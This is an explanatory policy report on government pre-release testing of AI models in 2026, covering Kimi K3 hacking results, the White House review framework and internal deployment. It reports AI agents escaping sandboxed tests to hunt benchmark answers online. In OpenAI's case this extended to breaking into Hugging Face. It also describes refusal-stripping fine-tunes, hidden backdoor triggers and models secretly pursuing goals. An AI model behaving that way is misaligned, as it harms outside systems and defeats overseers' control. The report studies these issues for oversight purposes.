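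*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. The institutes said they ran only some of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup." They did not elaborate, but one plausible reason is that testing a model on someone else's servers may reveal private test questions to whoever runs those servers.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The model earns partial credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading memory it shouldn't be able to access. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker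 run any program on the target.

The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Claude Mythos Preview had completed in the spring. The network has about 20 computers, and the attacker starts with access to it. Each model made 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models, average |
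|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported the American average on ExploitBench and noted that the institutes did not name the models behind it. K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for hacking, but far behind the American frontier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the gap. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, and the new model may copy common skills better than rare ones.

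K3 completed the whole network attack in one of 10 attempts. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of 10 attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

One success in 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones because it had a deliberate path for the attacker, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the result does not show how reliably K3 could attack real corporate networks. Low reliability is still a risk when attempts are cheap, because someone with a 10% chance of success against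 each of 10 similar networks has about a 65% chance of getting into at least one.

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of the tests. The institutes tested the American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The gap between what a criminal could actually do with K3 and with the best American models was therefore probably smaller than the gap between 32% and 76%.

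The institutes called their results preliminary. They used only ExploitBench to place K3 on CAISI's points scale, so its margin of error is wider than other models'. GLM-5.2 scored about 21% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own earlier report and 24% in the joint one, which suggests that set-up details can shift a score by a few percentage points. The assessment does not cover biology, chemistry or K3's behaviour when it works unsupervised. Constantin reported that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

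### What a test before the weights could still change

When the assessment appeared, Moonshot could still have delayed or cancelled the release of the weights, but Forkast reported that they came out on 27 July, as planned.

Four days was too short for most other remedies. Moonshot could have trained K3 to refuse hacking tasks, but anyone with the weights could have undone that. Removing the ability itself would have meant repeating part of K3's original training. Filters on Moonshot's own service would have worked only for people who used the model there.

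The assessment was probably more useful to defenders. A government that knows how capable an open model is, even a few days early, can warn companies and decide how urgently they need to fix their systems. This result was fairly reassuring, because K3 was much less capable than models that already existed. A worse result would have tested whether the British or American government could persuade Moonshot to hold back, though there is no public sign that either asked it to.

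K3's size also helped defenders somewhat. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it privately takes many expensive chips. Criminals could rent the chips or use a hosting company with loose rules, but few could run K3 at home.

The Center for a New American Security proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major release, including tests of jailbreaks and agent hijacking, according to Huxiu. The Kimi K3 assessment took two institutes seven days with a reduced set of tests. UK AISI's automated tests alone can take several days to run, so a 72-hour report would have to rely on an even smaller set. A report on that schedule could still have reached the first users of DeepSeek R1 months before CAISI's did.

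K3 launched publicly eleven days before the planned release of its weights, which is about enough time for UK AISI's automated tier of testing. Developers that open a hosted version first therefore give testers a useful chance to test the model before its weights are released, even if the developers never sign an agreement.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

Moonshot used the same sequence for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It opened the model to the public on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, shows that it released them. Government testers had 12 days between those dates, one more than for K3, but no government test of K3.1 Pro is documented, before or after the weights were released. CAISI had stopped publishing results for individual models by then, so it may have tested the model without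 telling the public.

K3.1 Pro was a more important model to test. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Moonshot built it by giving K3 much more training, so it is also an example of an update that made a tested model far more capable.

The best public evidence about its hacking ability comes from Moonshot, which says it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not push the limits of freely available models. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

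| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Few developers have given up capability for safety and published how much they gave up, so Moonshot deserves some credit. But the cuts were small compared with the gains over K3. The odds of solving a task were more than eight times higher for the released model than for K3, and would have been about 19 times higher without the cuts. Someone with the weights and suitable data might also be able to train the model in what Moonshot left out.

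*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until the weights came out. A government test in those 12 days could have shown whether K3.1 Pro still failed to achieve arbitrary code execution and how often it completed the simulated network. If Moonshot's figures are roughly right, the July assessment is now a badly outdated guide to what Chinese open models can do. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has no documented government test either, although Moonshot ranked it above its own model.

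Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and kept the weights private, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. There is no documented government test of the model. CAISI would find it harder to test than an open model because CAISI would have to send its questions to servers run by Alibaba or another host. If the test ran on Alibaba's servers, the company could see the questions and change the model during the test. But keeping the weights private also lets Alibaba fix a weakness after release or withdraw the model.

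In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees concluded that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. In an extreme case, a hidden backdoor might make a model write insecure code only when a particular phrase appears, and a benchmark without the phrase would not reveal it. CAISI's mandate includes searching for backdoors, but none of its published evaluations from 2026 reports such a search. The chairs also found that much of American companies' use of Chinese models is hard to track, so a warning might not reach everyone who needs it.

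### What China checks before release

China requires checks before many AI services open to the public, but they address different dangers from those covered by voluntary government testing. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, oversees the process. For most American chatbots, government review before release is voluntary.

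A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, lists 31 risks that companies have to check for. They fall into five groups and include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering those risks, and at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the latter. None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack or help design a biological weapon.

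In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Its developer seems to have adjusted it mainly for Chinese, the language that China's regulators and users care about. K3 would attempt cyberattacks, which suggests that China's rules had not required the safeguards American testers look for.

The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to that public. A developer that only publishes weights for foreign users may therefore not need an assessment. The authorities publish lists of registered services but not their test results, so those results can't substitute for a CAISI report.

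Chinese officials recognise the more severe risks. The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control over AI, but it is guidance and doesn't make testing compulsory. Hall wrote in 2026, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were due to discuss the subject. An agreement between them could in principle give testers in one country early access to models from the other, though the distrust that keeps Chinese developers away from CAISI would make that difficult.

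### Mistral and other developers

The French company Mistral AI is in a better position to cooperate. It attended the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul commitments, and France is an ally of the United States and Britain. Even so, there is no documented case of any government testing a Mistral model before deployment.

Mistral's largest recent release was Mistral Large 4. *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company opened a preview to the public on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release on 29 October. Government testers could therefore have had about three weeks to test the preview, almost twice as long as with either Kimi model.

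While training continued, Mistral gave selected partners the kind of version that testers want. This private version had lighter moderation, advanced cybersecurity functions and the preview's weights, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral lance une préversion de son LLM frontière Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article by an automated French news service. Mistral did not name the partners, so they could have included a government body. If they did not, private organisations had the less restricted model before any government tester did.

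The missing test probably matters less for Mistral Large 4 than for K3.1 Pro. By the developers' own figures, Mistral Large 4 scored 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark for programming agents, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%. But Mistral advertised its model's skill in cyber defence, and finding a flaw to fix it requires much the same ability as finding one to exploit.

France created its own institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in early 2025, so Mistral would not need to approach a foreign government for testing. Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it reports its risk assessments to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act lets the office demand access to a model and evaluate it, mainly when a company's information is insufficient or independent scientists warn of a serious risk. This power to investigate is stronger than any CAISI has, but it does not provide for routine testing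 before each release.

Government institutes have tested Mistral's models after release. In 2025, members of the international network of AI institutes tested how well the safeguards of Mistral Large, an earlier model, worked in ten languages.

Several other foreign developers signed at Seoul, including Cohere in Canada, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Canada and South Korea have AI safety institutes, which would be the natural testers under the Seoul text's "home government" wording. There is no documented case of either institute testing a domestic company's model before deployment. These companies' models have mostly been well behind the frontier, so their governments have had less reason to test them quickly.

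## The 2026 US review framework and its exclusion of open-weight models

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models all appeared after the public could use those models. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration set up a procedure for seeing the most capable American models earlier. It consists of a public executive order and a framework that the White House has kept private. According to every account of the framework, it excludes open-weight models.

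### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Most of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is about defending computer networks. Trump told agencies to harden federal systems and to form a clearinghouse in which officials and companies coordinate the search for software flaws. He also told them to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. The review of new models in section 3 is also meant to help defenders, by letting them use a powerful model before attackers have one like it.

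Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare the review. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had only a consulting role.

The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considered it notable that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision.

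The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Developers can use it to ask whether a model they are developing is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the order contains no criteria for selecting those partners.

The government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the date the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners", though news reports usually describe this as 30 days before public release. If a company planned to give partners a model on 1 October and release it to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that gave the government its model just one day before its partners would still meet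 the order's terms. By UK AISI's 2024 figures, a full 30 days is enough for automated tests and a round of manual work, but not for the deepest tier of testing.

Section 3 ends by specifying that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The order does not mention open weights, so an open-weight developer could have volunteered a model under its terms. The framework introduced the exclusion two months later.

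The benchmark tests only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which was strong in biology but weak at multi-stage cyberattacks, comes close to that description. The order also does not address models that deceive their overseers or greatly speed up AI research. Some of those models would probably be covered anyway, because a model that is very good at programming tends to be good at hacking too. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, which the order did not replace.

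### What is known of the August framework

A White House official confirmed on Monday 3 August that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House briefed a larger group of companies. Fortune (2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among the attendees.

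Nearly everything else comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously after that briefing. The main accounts are Axios' *Scoop*, the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), and Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), which is based on three people familiar with the policy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) added details from another person familiar with the briefing. The accounts agree on the main points, but few companies took part, so some of the reporters may have talked to the same people.

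| Subject | Reported term | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Closed, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Axios |
| Definitions | None that is clear for "state of the art" or "national security risk" | Axios, Nolan |
| Capabilities that count | Cybersecurity and hacking, measured by benchmarks | Ramkumar |
| Open models | Excluded | Axios, Ramkumar, Dahlkamp and colleagues |
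| Version submitted | As close to public release as possible | Axios |
| Security during review | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' use | Axios |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Axios |
| Less advanced developers | Many probably left out | Axios |

The accounts differ on the review's scope. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, but Ramkumar's sources mentioned only hacking, which is also the only subject of the order's benchmark. It is therefore more likely that the review covers hacking alone.

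The missing definition of "state of the art" matters more. If it means close to the best model available, the threshold rises with every new release. A model as capable as the one that alarmed US officials in April could fall outside the framework by December, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. Such a definition would also tend to leave out open-weight models even without an explicit exclusion, because they usually trail the best closed models by several months. A fixed threshold would avoid this, and the classified benchmark may contain one.

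Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. In June the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, but the terms it had written by August might not cover them.

The review is formally voluntary, but industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up afterwards. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That is an exaggeration for developers of open models, who may have no way to take part.

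Because the request is for near-final versions, reviewers may first see a model months after a company's staff began using it. The limits on employees' access could restrict that use during the review.

### Keeping the framework private

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document is still changing.

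Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. This seems right, because publishing the test tasks would help developers train for the test and perhaps help attackers. Disclosing the length of a review, the offices involved and the kinds of model covered would help attackers very little. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the text, arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are public records.

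*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The group, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy strengthens the largest developers, which know the terms, while smaller and open-source companies, mostly absent from the briefings, have to guess them. Before the August meeting, Semafor had similarly noted that companies without a briefing could find it hard to decide whether to opt in.

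Allied governments also lack information about the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and that the British government did not answer its questions. UK AISI is a more experienced tester than its US counterpart, so including it would be an easy way to get more out of a 30-day window.

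### Whether officials extended the framework to open models

Officials presented the exclusion as provisional from the start. According to Mitchell, they told companies at the 4 August briefing that they were considering including open-weight models in the framework. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, cited the Wall Street Journal's report that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities increased sharply.

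A week later WIRED reported that officials would almost certainly widen the framework. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the WIRED story, a White House official expected open models to come under the framework within months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. WIRED also reported that other parts of the government found the framework too vague and wanted fuller arrangements with the leading developers.

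There is no known announcement that the change took effect by early December 2026. Since the text is private, officials could have made the change and told only the companies concerned.

The lag between open and closed models suggests when the condition might be met. In the summer, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 around the middle of the year. At that lag, an open model would match Mythos between August and November 2026 and GPT-5.6 around the turn of the year. Mythos was unusually strong at hacking, so it might take longer to match. The framework covers American developers, but the leading open models are Chinese. American open models are further behind, so officials may not yet have faced one that met their condition.

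### What changes when anyone can download the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, in addition to using refusal training and filters. If these safeguards fail, it can change or withdraw the model.

Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is part of the weights. Someone who downloads the model runs it without the company's filters or monitoring, and can remove the refusals cheaply. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

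Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open models and signed by well over 100 companies, acknowledges that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

The timing of a government test matters much more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix copies that other people already have. The test should also cover the model both as published and in the most dangerous form that someone could reasonably give it. For a hosted model, testers can switch off the filters and see what the model does. For an open-weight model, they would also need to train it on hacking or biology, as a determined attacker might, which takes computing power, specialists and time.

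Test results for open-weight models also have to remain useful for longer. Better tools and prompts can make an old model more capable. A company can respond by restricting a model it hosts, but nobody can restrict weights that have already been downloaded, so testers would have to leave a margin for future improvements.

Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that open-weight models may be excluded partly because a safety review is fairly ineffective if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. That is a good reason not to spend weeks testing an open model's safeguards, but it does not apply to tests of what the model can do. If a test showed that an unreleased model could break into well-defended networks, the developer could keep the weights private, delay publication while defenders prepared, or remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did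 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These options are much less useful once the weights are public.

In the order's sequence, the government gets access first, trusted partners second and everyone else last. This suits hosted models best, because the developer controls who can use them at each stage. But an open-weight developer can follow the same sequence until it publishes the weights. Mistral gave selected partners a private version of Mistral Large 4 before publishing the model.

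Modification also makes it unclear which models the framework covers. An American company could take open weights, train them further and sell the result as a closed product. If that product were good enough at hacking, it would seem to meet the reported definition of a covered model, although the original model did not. The reported terms do not address this case.

### The record of American open-weight releases

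A developer can test for the worst case before releasing a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It published the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025, a year before the framework. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they rewarded it for solving relevant tasks with the help of web browsing, and for hacking, they trained it on security challenges in a programming environment. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models but did not advance it substantially.

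METR and SecureBio, two private non-profits that evaluate AI risks, were among the outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's method. CAISI tested gpt-oss after its release, as one of the four American models in its September 2025 comparison with DeepSeek. These reviews do not show whether a government tester had the weights before the launch, which OpenAI's 2024 agreement would have allowed.

It is unclear whether any government has tested Nvidia's Nemotron models or Amazon's Ergo. Neither company is known to have a testing agreement with CAISI, so a test before release would have required a separate arrangement, which both sides could have kept private. After release, testers could simply download the weights. CAISI no longer publishes results for individual models, so the lack of published results for these models is little evidence either way.

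Open-weight models can still be tested outside the framework. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publish some open-weight models and have agreements with CAISI that are separate from the framework and have no announced exception for open weights. UK AISI's remit has covered open models since 2023. The exclusion therefore matters most for developers that have no agreement, including Nvidia, Amazon and smaller companies.

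### Arguments over the exclusion

Nolan observed that the framework seems to exempt the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It could not have brought in those companies anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. American companies take part to stay on good terms with the government, which matters little to Chinese developers.

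Other measures would affect Chinese models more. According to Axios, the administration has considered making American companies that host them liable for security breaches, adding their developers to the Commerce Department's list of companies that need a licence for American supplies, and issuing an advisory against using the models. These measures would restrict use after release but would not give officials earlier access to the models.

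The summer's security incidents gave critics another argument. OpenAI disclosed in late July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mitchell reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models between 9 and 13 July. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* argued that such break-ins, which Anthropic also disclosed, undercut the case for the exemption. The models involved were closed, so the incidents are not direct evidence about open ones, but they show what can happen when a sufficiently capable model behaves unexpectedly, and open models are only some months behind. If a privately run open model did the same, its developer could not shut it down, as OpenAI could with its own models.

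Supporters of the exclusion worry that a review could lead to restrictions on open models. In the July letter, dated 11 days before the White House briefing, signatories including Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Anthropic did not sign it. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many independent researchers can find flaws in an open model, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

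These are strong arguments against a ban but weak ones against a voluntary test. The letter praises "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", and its argument about outside researchers applies mainly after release. These researchers can find more flaws than a few government testers would, but they cannot warn anyone before a model is released.

The burden of a review is a more serious objection. Some administration officials privately told WIRED that a test of up to 30 days could hold back development. Moonshot launched K3 and K3.1 Pro about three months apart, and an American competitor releasing at that pace would spend a third of its time waiting if each review took a month. High-security storage and detailed access logs would also cost a small company proportionately more than they cost Google. A developer that volunteered and got an alarming result would come under heavy pressure not to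 publish, whatever the order says about licensing.

The administration also wants more American open models. Tech Brew quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick in the week before the briefing. The timing suggests Huang may have influenced the exclusion, but no public account of the meetings shows that he did.

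The exclusion may still hurt some of the companies it was meant to help. Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune they feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, and some were unsure whether they could submit a model. Administration officials also worried that customers would prefer closed models, according to the Chinese account of WIRED's report. If only closed models can get official recognition, companies may avoid open ones even when they are cheaper.

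Banks could plausibly be the first buyers to rely on these reviews, because regulators expect them to check their suppliers. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* noted that officials had not said which results they would disclose. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* described the gap in testing as starting to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing among AI suppliers. These buyers could easily mistake a review for evidence that a model is secure or suitable for a bank. A review would show only that officials had examined the model's hacking ability, and the most dangerous models are the ones that qualify for review.

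Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed developers dominating the market than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, expected the framework's treatment of open models to help Chinese developers. But if buyers start insisting on reviewed models, Chinese open models would be at a disadvantage along with American ones.

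Letting open-weight developers opt in would answer much of the criticism. Small companies could get the same recognition that Google gets, and officials would see some models before the weights became public. The developers that most needed a test might still decline it, as they can now. PYMNTS's *White House Wants to Review AI Models Before Roll Out* reports that officials briefed Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, in May, which suggests they had open-weight companies in mind at an earlier stage.

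### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace the voluntary arrangement with a legal requirement. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework, Nolan reported. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, argued that the work belongs in an agency that people can see and question, not inside "the national security apparatus". Her objection to the NSA's role does not settle how open-weight models should be treated.

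The proposals seem likely to put most of the burden on closed developers. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes a dispute over a catastrophic-risk bill that opponents accused of "killing open source". The reply was that the bill would in practice not restrict open models, but would impose expensive requirements on the leading closed developers. Mowshowitz had not yet read the bill, so this is weak evidence of what it contains. He thought its opponents wanted a law that would prevent a catastrophe without ever imposing a hard restriction on an open model, which he considered impossible.

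## Models used inside the company before or without release, 2025 to 2026

A developer's staff may use a model for months before the developer has the near-final version that the White House framework asks for. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to its system card, six weeks before announcing the model.

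The June executive order limits officials' early access to 30 days before partners get a model. Under that limit, officials would have received Mythos Preview after 12 days of internal use, but GPT-4 only after about five months. They might never receive a model with no planned release.

Developers use these models for important work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in late 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. OpenAI's Sam Altman set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. A model used this way helps develop its successors, possibly before anyone outside the company has tested it.

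### Apollo Research's argument

*AI Behind Closed Doors* came from Apollo Research, the private evaluator that later tested Meta's first Muse Spark. It argues that companies will have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest workers. If a model could do their work, a company with hundreds of them might gain the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth far more than selling access to the model. Releasing the model would also help competitors catch up. If the first company to build human-level AI can take most of the market, it has good reason to say little about its progress.

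Stix and colleagues also expected internal models to have weaker protections than public ones. Researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. An internal model may also need access that a customer's chatbot doesn't have, such as to the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of new models. Companies have less commercial reason to test a model thoroughly when no customer will use it, so they may discover its faults only when something goes wrong.

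The report focuses on two dangers. A model that secretly pursued goals of its own could gain access to more and more resources through its work on AI research. A company whose models rapidly improved their successors could also become extremely powerful before governments noticed.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was little evidence about companies' internal use of AI models. They had a few examples of long internal use, such as OpenAI's Voice Engine, which the company finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. They had almost no information about how companies protected internal models.

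Most developers have released models faster than before, and even Mythos Preview went to selected partners, so the prediction that companies would stop releasing their best models has held up only partly. The prediction about weaker protections was more accurate, as OpenAI's experience in July 2026 showed.

### What the law requires for internal use

Kwon and Casper identified three reasons why regulation tends to miss internal models. First, many rules apply when a company "deploys" a model or puts it on the market, and it is often unclear whether internal use counts. Second, a company can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants without a release that would prompt a new assessment. Third, regulators learn about an internal model mainly from its developer, whereas users, journalists and competitors can all examine a public one.

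The table summarises their account of the main American and European rules as of January 2026.

| Law | Duties that reach internal use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use; a confidential summary of those risks every quarter; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | "Extensive" internal use has no definition; the state gets summaries, with no independent way to check them |
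| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a register of large developers | The same, plus no protection for whistleblowers; covers only models with a link to New York |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk assessment throughout a model's life; reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill | Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only to models that leave the developer's custody |

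SB 53 addresses internal use more directly than most AI laws, though it does not require a company to publish a transparency report on a model that only its staff use. The company must review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. The law does not specify whether "extensively" depends on the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the model. The framework that the law requires from the company must also address the risk that an internal model gets around the company's oversight.

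Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models depends on how several provisions are read together. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, including for its "own use". The rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market, but a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since companies usually connect internal models to other software, Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models. The exemption for scientific research is narrow, and they think it should not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development.

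No regulator or court seems to have tested this reading. It also fits awkwardly with their finding that the EU's AI Office would mainly receive a company's general safety framework for an internal model. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the more detailed report should be due as well. The reading concerns use within the EU, so it might not cover an American company that used a model only in its American offices.

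Under the federal bill, officials could demand a model's weights only from a developer they already knew the bill covered, and they might never learn of a company that released nothing.

None of these laws gives government testers routine access to internal models. California's quarterly summaries come closest to regular oversight, but they contain only what each company chose to test and report.

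### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented harm from an internal model occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of the models' hacking ability, and ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

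Two models took part in the Hugging Face incident. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, although the test version had fewer safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that only a small number of employees used. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and work with other agents, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

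In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the model an "even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that a launch was coming. A week later, the company said the model was a research prototype "never intended for public release".

The dates below come from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August.

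| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI starts the main training runs for several research models, including the one behind the incident |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; an internal team notices such behaviour around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking evaluation; on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
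| 4–5 July | The agents' activity disables an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and stop the evaluation |
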